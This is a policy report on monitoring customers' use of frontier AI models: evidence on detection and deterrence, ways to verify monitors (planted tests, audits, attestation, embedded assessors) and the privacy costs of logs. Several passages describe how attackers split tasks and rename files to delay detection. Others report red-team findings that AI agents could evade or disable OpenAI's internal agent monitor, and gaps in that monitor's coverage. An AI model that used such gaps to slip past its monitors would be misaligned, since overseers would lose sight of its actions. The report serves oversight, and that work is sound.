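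Attackers try to avoid detection by splitting tasks, hiding their location and stealing keys. The effort this takes probably makes some less committed people give up. But stealing keys harms honest customers, who pay for the attack and come under suspicion. Stricter monitoring of new accounts could make trusted customers' keys more valuable to thieves. A developer should count these thefts when it assesses whether its program has reduced misuse.

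Wybitul expects identity checks to deter some attackers, but presents this as part of a proposal and did not test it.

### No comparison of monitored and unmonitored customers

No developer appears to have published a comparison of misuse between monitored and unmonitored customers, or before and after a trusted access program began. When Anthropic explained why it stores logs, it described kinds of misuse that can be detected only by linking sessions, but it gave no detection rates.

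A simple comparison of alerts from customers with zero data retention and customers with full logs would be misleading. Customers with zero data retention produce fewer alerts partly because nobody can search their history, so they could look safer. They also tend to be large, regulated companies, whose employees may misuse models less for other reasons. Comparing the months before and after OpenAI started Trusted Access in February 2026 would also be misleading, because new models, better classifiers and new open-weight competitors arrived in the same period, and any of them could have changed the amount of misuse.

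OpenAI and Anthropic are introducing their new monitoring systems to customers in phases, which could help them learn more about whether monitoring reduces misuse. Among customers who are equally ready, a developer could choose at random who gets the system first, then compare the two groups on an outcome it can observe with or without logs, such as the number of attacks that outside investigators trace to each group's stolen keys. Serious attacks are rare, so the developers would probably have to pool their results for a year or more. Even a well-run trial would not measure how often attackers switch to open-weight models, unless investigators could also tell which model the attackers used.

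### Prescription drug monitoring

Prescription drug monitoring offers better evidence on total harm. US states keep databases of prescriptions for opioid painkillers and other often misused drugs, so a doctor can check whether a patient is already getting the same drug from other doctors. States set up these databases at different times, and some later required doctors to consult them, so researchers can compare overdose deaths across states before and after each change. Coroners record these deaths whether or not the database showed anything suspicious.

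*The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare* (Buchmueller and Carey, 2018) studied patients in the US public insurance program for older and disabled people. Where doctors had to consult a prescription database, the share of patients who got opioids from five or more doctors fell by about 8%, and the share who used five or more pharmacies fell by more than 15%. Databases that doctors were free to ignore had no measurable effect. This suggests that an AI developer's stored logs achieve little unless a person or software checks them before fulfilling a customer's request.

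The effect on deaths is less certain. *Association Between Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs and Nonfatal and Fatal Drug Overdoses* (Fink et al., 2018) reviewed 17 studies and found weak evidence that the programs reduced fatal overdoses. But three of the six studies that looked at heroin found more heroin overdoses after a program began, which suggests that some people had moved to an illegal drug.

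Switching to a substitute can cancel out the benefit of a restriction. In 2010 the manufacturer of the painkiller OxyContin made the pills harder to crush and inject. This restricted the product rather than monitoring its users, so it resembles making a model refuse more requests. Evans, Lieber and Power (2019) estimated in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* that each opioid death the change prevented was replaced by a heroin death.

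Monitoring could be more or less effective for AI than for opioids. People with an addiction have a strong need to find a substitute, whereas someone who is merely curious about hacking may lose interest. Switching may also do less harm with AI, because an open-weight model is usually less capable than the restricted one, while heroin is more dangerous than the pills it replaces. But switching is easier with AI, since an attacker only needs to download a model once, and a drug user has to find a dealer and keep buying. The opioid studies therefore can't be used to estimate how much monitoring would reduce harm from AI, but they do show that misuse of a monitored product can fall while total harm falls little or not at all.

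### Screening of DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order face a problem closer to that of AI developers. Someone could use the DNA to rebuild a dangerous virus, so many companies check who the customer is and compare each ordered sequence with known pathogens. Such attacks are so rare that nobody can measure whether screening prevents them, so the comparison with AI is useful only for detection.

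Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt tested DNA suppliers' screening by ordering disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies. They split the sequence between suppliers, much as an attacker splits a hacking task between accounts, and hid parts of it among harmless DNA. They reported in 2024 that 36 of the companies filled the orders.

Known weaknesses in monitoring can be repaired. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used AI to redesign dangerous proteins so that their sequences no longer resembled the originals. The screening software could not detect the redesigned sequences reliably. After its suppliers improved it, the software caught on average about 97% of those most likely to work. The researchers did not make the proteins, so they relied on computer predictions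 of which ones would work.

A DNA company can hold an order for days while an expert examines it, and it can compare the order with a list of dangerous organisms. An AI developer has seconds to review a request, and no list of harmful requests could cover dual-use work such as cybersecurity. If DNA companies let most of the disguised orders through despite these advantages, AI developers have little reason to assume, without a similar test, that their own monitors would do better.

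### How strong the evidence is for each claim

| Claim | Grade | What would improve the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects misuse | Good in experiments, but nobody knows the share caught in real use | Detection rates for planted attacks in real traffic, with separate error rates for security professionals |
| Monitoring interrupts misuse | Moderate for propaganda and for blocking single requests; weak for fast, distributed hacking | The time from first misuse to first alert and to ban, for all serious cases |
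| Monitoring deters misuse | Weak; attackers try to hide, but many return after a ban | A random order of introduction, with outcomes that don't depend on the logs |
| Monitoring lowers total harm | No direct evidence for AI; mixed evidence for opioids | Counts of victims and attacks across all models, including open-weight ones |

A developer choosing a policy should be cautious about how much benefit it assumes from monitoring. In the earlier comparison, which used invented figures, harm came to $100 million under open access, $42 million under monitored access and $30 million under denial. The $42 million figure assumed that monitoring deters 40% of attackers, which nobody has shown. Without any deterrence, and with the 65.8% detection rate that Brown and colleagues measured instead of the assumed 50%, harm under monitored access comes to about $61 million. Monitored access is still better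 than open access if the monitoring costs less than the $39 million of harm it prevents. But to justify it over denial, honest customers would have to gain about $31 million from the model, instead of $12 million.

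## Verifying that monitoring works as claimed

The last calculation assumed that a developer catches 65.8% of attacks, the rate a research system achieved in an experiment. The developer's own system could do much better or much worse, and so could the bank's. If access depends on monitoring capacity, somebody has to measure that capacity rather than rely on what applicants say about it.

### What has to be verified

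A customer such as the bank has to show that its logs include every request from its employees and AI agents. It also has to show that someone other than the request's sender reads the alerts, and that action follows when an alert turns out to be true. A bank could meet the first requirement without the second, for example by storing every prompt but leaving 3,000 alerts unopened.

A developer has to show that its detector works and that it uses customers' data only as promised. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that outsiders need to know whether a developer's monitors cover all its deployments and how the company responds to worrying behaviour. Jotautaitė's *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (2026) proposes six testable claims about coverage, capability, trust and disclosure. Both are about AI agents that developers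 run internally, but the same questions apply to customers' traffic.

### Questionnaires, contracts and certificates

The cheapest method is to send the customer a questionnaire. The answers show what an honest customer believes about its monitoring, and a contract adds a penalty for lying. But the penalty matters only if someone can discover the lie, so a contract still requires another way to check the customer's answers.

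Developers' answers about their monitoring deserve more trust when a regulator asks the questions. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer for misleading answers. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) reports that in October the EU AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information on security, external evaluation and how they monitor people's use of their models.

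Security certificates require an outside auditor. For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Only security is required, but the company can add other subjects, such as confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers how the controls are designed on a given date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether staff followed them over a period of months.

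The company writes its own list of controls, and the auditor checks only those. If the bank lists a rule that staff open every alert within 24 hours, the auditor checks the times on a sample of alerts. Durner's *OpenAI Launch* quotes an early OpenAI notice that mentions a Type 2 report against the security criteria. The bank could learn a good deal from such a report about how OpenAI keeps intruders out, but little about whether OpenAI's classifiers detect misuse.

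ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. The auditor checks that the organisation has assigned responsibilities, assesses risks, monitors its AI systems in operation and has decided when to keep event logs. The standard sets no minimum detection rate, so a company could in principle hold the certificate while its detector missed nine attacks in ten, as long as it followed its own procedures. These certificates are therefore better evidence that a company protects its logs than that it detects attacks.

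### Inspecting the records

An inspector can also compare records that different parties keep. The developer's bill shows how many requests the bank's accounts sent in a month. If the bill covers a million requests and the bank's log contains 940,000, the bank has to explain the other 60,000.

The inspector can then draw a random sample of alerts and check who opened each one and how soon. If the bank decided to suspend someone, the inspector can check whether that person's login stopped working. The sample should include alerts that the bank dismissed as false.

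The most detailed public example is *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), which covers OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents. That system is separate from the one that looks for misuse by customers. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had access to OpenAI's code and the monitor's instructions and interviewed about a dozen staff. They wanted to know how much of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored and whether an agent could disable or evade the monitor.

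*Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports that visiting researchers estimated that 75% to 94% of agent traffic from OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring. For internal coding agents, the figure was 99.2%. "Eligible" means only that OpenAI intended the traffic to reach the monitor. The monitor skipped one kind of event, which probably left about 10% of the coding agents' eligible traffic unmonitored from May to July. OpenAI's staff had noticed the problem before the researchers arrived and fixed it during their stay. Bot Mutiny notes that the 10% figure is very uncertain because OpenAI had not logged the data needed to calculate it.

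Gaps like these limit how much misuse a monitor can catch. If it catches 95% of the misuse in the traffic it covers, but covers only 75% to 94% of the traffic, it catches 71% to 89% overall. The true figure could be lower, because an attacker who learns of a gap will use it.

Inspectors can't measure what the detector missed, since an attack that raised no alert doesn't appear in the alert records. And if staff know when the inspector is coming, they can tidy up the alert queue beforehand.

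### Planted test cases

To find out what a detector misses, a tester has to send it misuse on purpose and count the alerts. Researchers ran this kind of test when they ordered disguised influenza fragments from DNA companies.

Suppose a tester plants 59 cases and the detector catches them all. A detector that caught only 95% of such cases would have a 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%, chance of doing this, and a worse detector would have a lower chance. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the detector catches at least 95% of cases like these. To show a detection rate of at least *c* with the same confidence, the tester needs ln 0.05 / ln *c* cases, rounded up, and the detector must catch all of them. For a rate of 99%, that is 299 cases.

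| Detection rate to show, with 95% confidence | Tests needed if the detector catches all | Tests needed if it misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

A test that allows no misses often fails good detectors. A detector that catches 99% of cases has only a 55% chance of catching 59 in a row. If the test uses 93 cases and permits one miss, the same detector passes 76% of the time, and a pass supports the same conclusion. The tester must choose the number of cases and permitted misses in advance. A clean run of 59 doesn't support that conclusion if the company repeated the test until it got one.

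The calculation holds only for misuse that resembles the tests. Fifty-nine rewordings of one request amount to little more than a single test, because a detector that recognises one will probably recognise the rest. If 50 of the 59 cases are blunt requests for malware and nine are attacks split across sessions, a perfect score supports a detection rate of only about 72% for the split attacks. To show 95% for each kind, a tester needs 59 cases of each.

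Real attackers also change their methods once they know how a detector works. In the experiment by Brown and colleagues, testers delayed detection by renaming files. Some test cases should therefore come from people who know the system and are trying to beat it. The tester also has to try every route to the model, since cases sent through the bank's main account would not reveal an internal tool that bypasses the monitor.

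A detector that flagged everything would pass all these tests, so the tester also has to plant harmless cases. By the same arithmetic, if the detector flags none of 299 harmless cases, the tester can be 95% confident that it flags at most 1% of such use. For the two-person security firm, the harmless cases should be ordinary penetration tests, which detectors flag much more often than routine programming.

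Planted cases can also test the bank's reviewers. If the reviewers don't know which alerts are real, the tester can see whether they open a planted one, how long they take and what they do next. For a stolen login, how quickly they respond may matter more than what they conclude.

Developers and outsiders already stage attacks to test the monitors that watch developers' own agents. METR (2026) describes a three-week exercise in which one of its staff attacked part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. The tester found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed, but none that severely undermined the main claims in the company's risk report. The exercise also produced recordings of covert attacks, which a tester could reuse. *How our new Control Red Team is stress-testing frontier monitors* describes a team for such work at AISI, the UK government's institute.

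No developer appears to have published results from tests in which an outsider plants misuse to see whether the developer's monitoring of customers catches it. Someone designing an access policy would most like to see those results.

### Remote attestation

A planted test shows whether the detector notices misuse, but not who else reads the prompts. For that, engineers can use remote attestation, in which hardware proves to a distant computer which software is running. If the bank held the key to its own encrypted log, the process could work like this:

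1. An auditor whom the bank trusts examines the developer's scanning software and computes its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character.
2. The developer starts the software in a protected part of a server's memory, which the server's administrators cannot read.
3. The processor computes the hash of the software it has loaded and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
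4. The bank's computer checks the signature and compares the hash with the auditor's.
5. If the two match, the bank's computer releases the key that decrypts the log.

If a developer secretly added a line of code to copy the prompts, the hash would change and the bank would not release the key. In a 2026 talk for the computing association USENIX, Tetali argues that encryption, protected processing of this kind and attestation give stronger guarantees than a written policy, and that outsiders can audit them.

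Besides the problems with appeals, incidents and updates, Tetali names trust boundaries and operational trade-offs as difficulties. A trust boundary separates the parts of a system that must be trusted from the rest. Here the bank still has to trust the auditor and the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have extracted secrets from protected chips when they had physical access to the machine. The protection also ends when information leaves the chip, so the scanner's hash doesn't prove what OpenAI's staff do with an alert once they receive it.

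Engineers who can't read the scanner's memory will probably take longer to find out why it crashed, and during an attack they may be unable to read the conversations that would explain it. Updates are a particular problem for misuse detection because attackers keep changing their methods. Every new version has a new hash, so the auditor has to examine it before the bank can accept it. If the bank insists on a slow review, it runs an outdated detector until the review is finished.

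Attestation also doesn't show that the approved software is good at finding misuse, so it is most useful when combined with planted tests. A tester can use 299 planted cases to establish what one version of the detector catches, and attestation then shows that the developer is still running that version.

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing would be an obvious candidate for such proof. When the company previewed it in August, The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that outsiders could not yet check the central claim, that the system finds patterns across conversations without anyone at OpenAI reading them.

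### What outside assessors may see and publish

Every method for checking a developer depends on access, which the developer controls. In November 2025 OpenAI still required its outside assessors to submit publications for its written approval, according to contract extracts in its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in early 2026 in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta took part and METR assessed the risks from their internal agents. That autumn, after the three-week exercise at OpenAI, OpenAI and Anthropic announced programs that place assessors inside their companies.

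Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff use company equipment and internal tools, and Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

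OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. METR and Transluce are nonprofits, Apollo Research tests whether models deceive their developers, and Goodfire studies what happens inside models. The page lists monitoring systems among what they will evaluate. But OpenAI's description, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), limits the first assessments to training and internal use. The monitoring they evaluate is therefore of OpenAI's models and agents, not its customers.

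| Assessment | Subject | Restrictions | Public result on monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | Monitoring of internal agents | OpenAI could redact whatever it judged confidential or sensitive | Gaps in coverage and ways past the monitor |
| METR at Anthropic, since October | Risk assessments | Anthropic can require some redactions; METR can disclose that it did | None so far |
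| Apollo Research at OpenAI, four months | Whether models work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Two reports to come |
| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks from early December | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | OpenAI decides what Transluce sees; no published results on models used only internally | Report to come |

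METR will also assess misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, with access to the run's monitoring records. The two organisations have provisionally agreed on a second test of OpenAI's monitor, which could show whether OpenAI's repairs worked. Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026) reported that OpenAI told METR it had repaired every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but that METR had not checked. The public therefore has only OpenAI's word that the monitor has improved since July.

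Sam Altman had promised outsiders "employee level" access, but many AI safety researchers told NPR that the program falls far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that OpenAI had not kept Altman's pledge. Transluce, which has an interest in the program's success, acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted findings.

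Even when an outside evaluator has deep access, readers may see little of the evidence behind its conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out of its work at the company, examines how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that might help its competitors progress faster.

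Developers have a good reason to redact how a detector works, because attackers would read the report too. According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, which seems fair if the time has a limit. But these reasons hardly apply to the number of planted cases, the number caught and the date of the test. An assessor's contract could guarantee the right to publish those figures, whatever else the developer redacts.

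Payment can also influence assessors. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so Mowshowitz thinks its role looks like contract work. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims still depend on evaluations that companies produce themselves or buy from vendors they choose. It proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators.

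### Why customer-held logs are harder to check

When a developer stores its customers' logs, one team of assessors can examine the monitoring of thousands of customers in one place. When customers hold the logs, as they can under Private Safety Processing and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the assessors need permission from each customer. A bank may have to refuse because the conversations contain information about its clients.

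The customer could also delete or rewrite an awkward record. A developer could make this detectable without keeping the text, because every request still passes through its computers. It could keep a hash of each exchange, computed with a random value stored only in the customer's record so that nobody could work out short prompts by guessing. An auditor at the bank would later recompute the hashes from the log, and any missing or altered exchange would leave one of the developer's hashes without a match. OpenAI already keeps an index of the records in customers' storage, which would at least reveal a deletion.

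Matching hashes would prove that the log is complete, but not that anyone read the alerts. With the bank's consent, the developer could plant test cases among the bank's own requests and see whether the bank reports them. If it doesn't, either the detector or the review has failed. These tests expose careless customers but not dishonest ones, because managers who have agreed to a test can make sure their staff pass it. To detect misuse by a front company, the developer needs to receive some form of the alert directly.

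### A minimum standard for deployers

No standards body appears to have published a minimum standard for how deployers should detect and handle misuse of frontier models. ETSI, a European standards body, issued baseline security requirements for AI in 2025. Under these, operators must log system and user actions, but there is no required detection rate. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, which Transluce will use to document the conditions it works under, applies to evaluators, not deployers.

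In the United States, even the government's list of trusted partners has no public criteria. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that NIST, the federal standards institute, consult the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency and publish criteria based on the functions a partner performs. Those criteria would be a natural place to require proof of monitoring.

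Under the June executive order, the NSA's director both sets the classified standard for dangerous hacking ability and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. In the same proposal, the Federation wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres as assessors, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The extra step would take time, which matters if open-weight models are only months behind, but the centres already work for the department under contract.

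A standard for deployers could start with a few requirements that an outsider can check:

- Each request carries a code for the person or agent that sent it, and the number of requests in the log matches the developer's bill.
- The log lasts at least 30 days, and the people whose use it records cannot change it.
- Someone other than the sender opens each serious alert within a fixed time, such as four hours, and records the decision and the reasons.
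- An outsider reviews a random sample of closed alerts every year.
- An outsider plants at least 59 cases for each kind of misuse that the customer's access makes easier, along with harmless ones, and sends the results to the developer.

Verification requirements should rise with the access tier. A signed statement may be enough for an ordinary account, where the model still refuses dangerous requests. For a model that will write working exploits, the developer should ask for planted tests before granting access and again after any major change to the detector.

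The bank could meet all five requirements with its existing auditors and security staff. The two-person firm could not, but it could send its traffic through a monitoring service shared by many small firms. The tester could then spread the planted cases across all the service's clients, because the clients share the same detector and reviewers. The two partners would only have to prove that all their requests reach the service, which the developer's bill would show.

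## Privacy costs and how to limit them

A monitoring service shared by many small security firms would hold details of unrepaired security flaws at all of those firms' clients. Any log of model use carries a similar risk, because people put other people's information into prompts. Suppose a bank employee asks a model to draft a reply to a client who has fallen behind on a loan because his wife is ill. The log shows how the employee works, what the client owes and what illness his wife has. The employee and the client have contracts with the bank, but the wife hasn't agreed to anything and doesn't know the log exists.

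Identity checks create a further privacy risk for independent programmers and small firms. The two partners at the security firm gave a passport and a face scan to get access, so someone who broke into both the identity records and the logs of their requests could connect their identities to everything they had asked.

### Confidential material in another company's hands

Lawyers, doctors and banks have legal duties of confidentiality, which they may breach by letting the wrong company store a document, even if nobody there reads it. Anthropic reports that its customers work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information and drug-safety reports. Organisations that handle US health records under a special contract with Anthropic can use its strongest models only in certain configurations.

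A fraud case in New York shows that investigators can obtain records of what people tell an AI model about their legal problems. Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Claude to write reports about his possible defence after learning that he was the target of an investigation. FBI agents who searched his home seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. Heppner claimed that the documents were protected by attorney-client privilege, which keeps confidential communications with a lawyer out of court.

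In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) rejected Heppner's claim that his chats with Claude were privileged. The judge reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use it. He also held that the chats were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect them, train on them and disclose them to others, including regulators. Heppner had also given up the privilege for any information from his lawyers that he shared with Claude.

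The government found the documents in Heppner's home, so a shorter retention period at Anthropic would not have helped him. But the argument about the privacy policy could affect anyone whose provider keeps the right to read and disclose chats. Lawfare criticises this argument because law firms that store privileged files with cloud companies do not normally lose confidentiality. According to AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner*, the ruling in Warner v Gilbarco reached the opposite conclusion on the same day.

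A law firm with a commercial contract has a better argument than Heppner had, because Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* does not apply where the company processes data on a commercial customer's behalf. Anthropic also does not train on such data without permission. The firm's lawyers should still check who may read a flagged conversation, since customers' objections in June included the right to review one. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* names Microsoft among the companies that restricted internal use because of the 30-day retention rule.

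Confidential material can also reach a developer without its owner's knowledge. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) warns that any supplier can switch its product to one of these models overnight. If a bank has refused the 30-day rule but its software supplier has accepted it, the bank's client data could still end up in the developer's logs. The bank should therefore require suppliers to disclose which models they use and how long the developers keep the data.

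Some business leaders have a different objection, which concerns competition more than privacy. In *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much*, Nolan (2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, thinks companies hand over their know-how every time an employee corrects a model. Nolan points out that Microsoft sells an alternative.

### Leaked identity documents

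Identity checks create a second store of sensitive data. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that hackers had stolen users' information through a contractor. The Record's *Discord says 70,000 users had government IDs exposed in third-party breach* quotes the company's estimate that about 70,000 users may have had photos of their identity documents exposed. The hackers claimed a larger number, which Discord called part of an extortion attempt.

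The contractor, 5CA, worked on customer support. Discord said the breach affected only people who had contacted its support or trust and safety teams. So even if a developer chooses a careful verification company, users' passports can still leak through the staff who handle complaints and appeals. Anthropic reduces this risk by leaving the documents on Persona's platform.

Persona checks identities for both OpenAI and Anthropic. In February 2026, researchers found nearly 2,500 of its files open to anyone on a server authorised for US government use, according to *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* (Gioino, 2026). The files contained code that runs in users' browsers, and Gioino does not report that any passports leaked. Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, said the same code was already on every user's device and that the company did not consider the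 exposure a major vulnerability.

The files did show that Persona offers 269 kinds of check, including comparing faces with watchlists and searching for bad publicity in 14 categories, such as terrorism and espionage. Song said clients choose which checks they need. Developers should publish the checks they have chosen, because someone who agrees to prove their identity may not expect a search of their press coverage.

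Developers should also have images of customers' faces and identity documents deleted as soon as the check is over, because customers can't change a stolen face as they could a password. A reviewer may need to see the document again during an appeal, so a developer could keep the images only for people who failed the check, and only until the deadline for an appeal. To stop one passport from verifying many accounts, the developer needs to keep only a coded version of the document number.

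### Stored chats in court

A court can order a company to keep data past its promised deletion date. The 2025 preservation order in The New York Times' suit against OpenAI covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and ordinary API customers, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, the education plan or customers with zero data retention (ZDR). In the example, OpenAI would have had to keep the security firm's prompts indefinitely, but not the bank's if the bank had ZDR.

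The two sides later agreed to end this duty as of 26 September 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. OpenAI also had to keep preserving the output of accounts linked to a list of websites. In October, OpenAI said that the stored data dated from April to September, that only a small legal and security team could open it, and that it was not sharing the data with anyone at that time.

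In November 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers a different set of chats, totaling 20 million conversations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes them as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024. Unlike the preservation order, the sample excluded the Team plan (since renamed Business) and all API customers. The court rejected OpenAI's offer to search for the relevant conversations instead, and Judge Sidney Stein upheld the decision on 5 January 2026. He found that the sample's limited size, the removal of identifying details and an existing protective order adequately protected users' privacy, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

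These conversations predate the preservation order, so OpenAI had them because it stores chats as part of its ordinary business. Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026) reports that OpenAI holds tens of billions of logs, so the sample is at most about 0.2% of them. Removing names protects some people less than others. The client with the overdue loan might be unrecognisable without his name, but someone who describes a rare disease, a small town and an unusual job may still be identifiable.

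A 30-day limit reduces the data a court can reach if the data is deleted before any dispute starts. Only data that nobody stored is safe from a preservation order. Moving the log to the bank's servers makes it harder to obtain in a suit against the developer, but someone suing the bank could still ask for it.

Some customers worry more about governments seeing their data than about newspapers seeing it. Forrester noted that Anthropic's 30-day period matches one in the White House's framework for sharing models before release, and concluded that safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" had become adjacent concepts. The match is weak evidence of a connection, because the framework covers access to models, not customers' prompts. A better reason for concern is that a government can use ordinary legal process to demand any log that exists.

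### When the employer reads the log

Private Safety Processing and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards can keep conversations from the developer's staff by leaving those conversations with the customer. This may be worse for the bank's employees, because their employer might care much more than a stranger at Anthropic would about whether they asked a model about depression, pregnancy or how to deal with an unfair manager.

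In a case involving similar logs, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined the Lombardy Region €50,000 in April 2025 for keeping employees' email metadata (such as senders, recipients and times) for 90 days and their web browsing logs for a year. The region had also kept technical help desk records for nearly ten years, according to DLA Piper (2025). ADVANT Nctm's *Metadata, the Italian Data Protection Authority intervenes* (2025) explains that the Garante's guidance sets 21 days as the ordinary limit for email metadata, and that the region had not assessed the risks to its employees beforehand.

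The region argued that email was a tool people needed for work. Freshfields reports that the Garante replied that storing the metadata for so long was remote monitoring, which under Italian law requires an agreement with the trade unions. In a second case, on 12 March 2026, the Garante fined a company €50,000 over email backups and a year of browsing logs. The records made monitoring possible, so whether the company had used them to monitor anyone did not matter, according to Simmons & Simmons' *What changes for data controllers after the Italian DPA's decision*. The law firm Portolano Cavallo criticised this reasoning as a step backwards from a reform of Italian labour law.

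Neither case was about AI, and other countries have different labour laws. But a prompt usually reveals more than the time and recipient of an email, and 30 days is longer than 21. An Italian bank that wants customer-held logs should therefore first get a union agreement or permission from the labour inspectorate, and assess the risks in writing.

The agreement could also limit how managers use the log. For instance, the bank could replace employees' names with codes and let the security team look up a name only after a serious alert. It could also forbid managers to use prompts in performance reviews. These rules hardly weaken detection, because the software can look for patterns in coded accounts as easily as in named ones.

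### Questions people stop asking

People may also avoid asking lawful questions because someone might read them. Jonathon Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use*, found that traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects dropped abruptly after June 2013, when newspapers revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, found that people also made fewer Google searches for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the US government.

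Both studies suggest that people censor themselves even when what they want to read or search for is legal. But they concern secret government surveillance that became front-page news. A company's 30-day log might frighten people less, or more if the company is their employer. A bank employee who wants to know how the law protects whistleblowers has good reason not to ask a model if the bank's security team can read its logs.

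The evidence about AI itself is less direct. After the Heppner ruling, more than a dozen major law firms published warnings to clients, according to The Next Web's *A US judge ruled that a fraud defendant's AI chats with Claude* (2026). These warnings don't show whether people ask fewer questions. A developer could find out by comparing how often people raise sensitive but lawful topics before and after it changes its retention rules, using a system such as Clio that summarises conversations in groups.

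### The tests in European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a lawful basis for using personal data. Consent can't be the basis for a log of prompts, because people like the client's wife never gave it. Developers are more likely to rely on "legitimate interests", which involves a three-part test:

- the organisation has a legitimate purpose;
- it needs to use the data to achieve that purpose;
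- the rights and interests of the people concerned do not outweigh it.

In an archived privacy policy, Anthropic cites legitimate interests and legal obligation as its legal bases for using prompts and outputs to investigate fraud and crime. Under the GDPR, an organisation must also collect no more data than it needs, use it only for purposes compatible with the original one, and delete it when it is no longer needed. To process information about health, religion or political opinions, the organisation needs a further justification in addition to a basis such as legitimate interests.

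Who has to pass these tests depends on who controls the data. When a business customer sends data to Anthropic, the customer normally decides what happens to it, and Anthropic is a "processor" that follows the customer's instructions. But if a developer stores prompts for its own safety purposes, on terms the customer cannot refuse, the developer is arguably a "controller" for that storage and needs its own lawful basis.

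Keeping data for 30 days easily passes the first part of the test, because preventing cyberattacks is a legitimate purpose. Necessity is harder to show. Anthropic has explained why it must store data for some time, but not why it needs 30 days. It could settle this by publishing how far apart the linked requests were in the cases it has confirmed. If ten days of logs would have been enough to recognise 90 of 100 cases, Anthropic would have to justify keeping everybody's data for another 20 days to recognise the other ten.

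A regulator could also ask whether Anthropic needs its own copy. Anthropic offers customer-held logs, which shows that a less intrusive method exists, at least for customers able to use it. Unless detection is much worse under that method, Anthropic will find it hard to argue that it needs to store those customers' data itself. The argument is stronger for the two-partner firm, because it has nobody independent to review its alerts.

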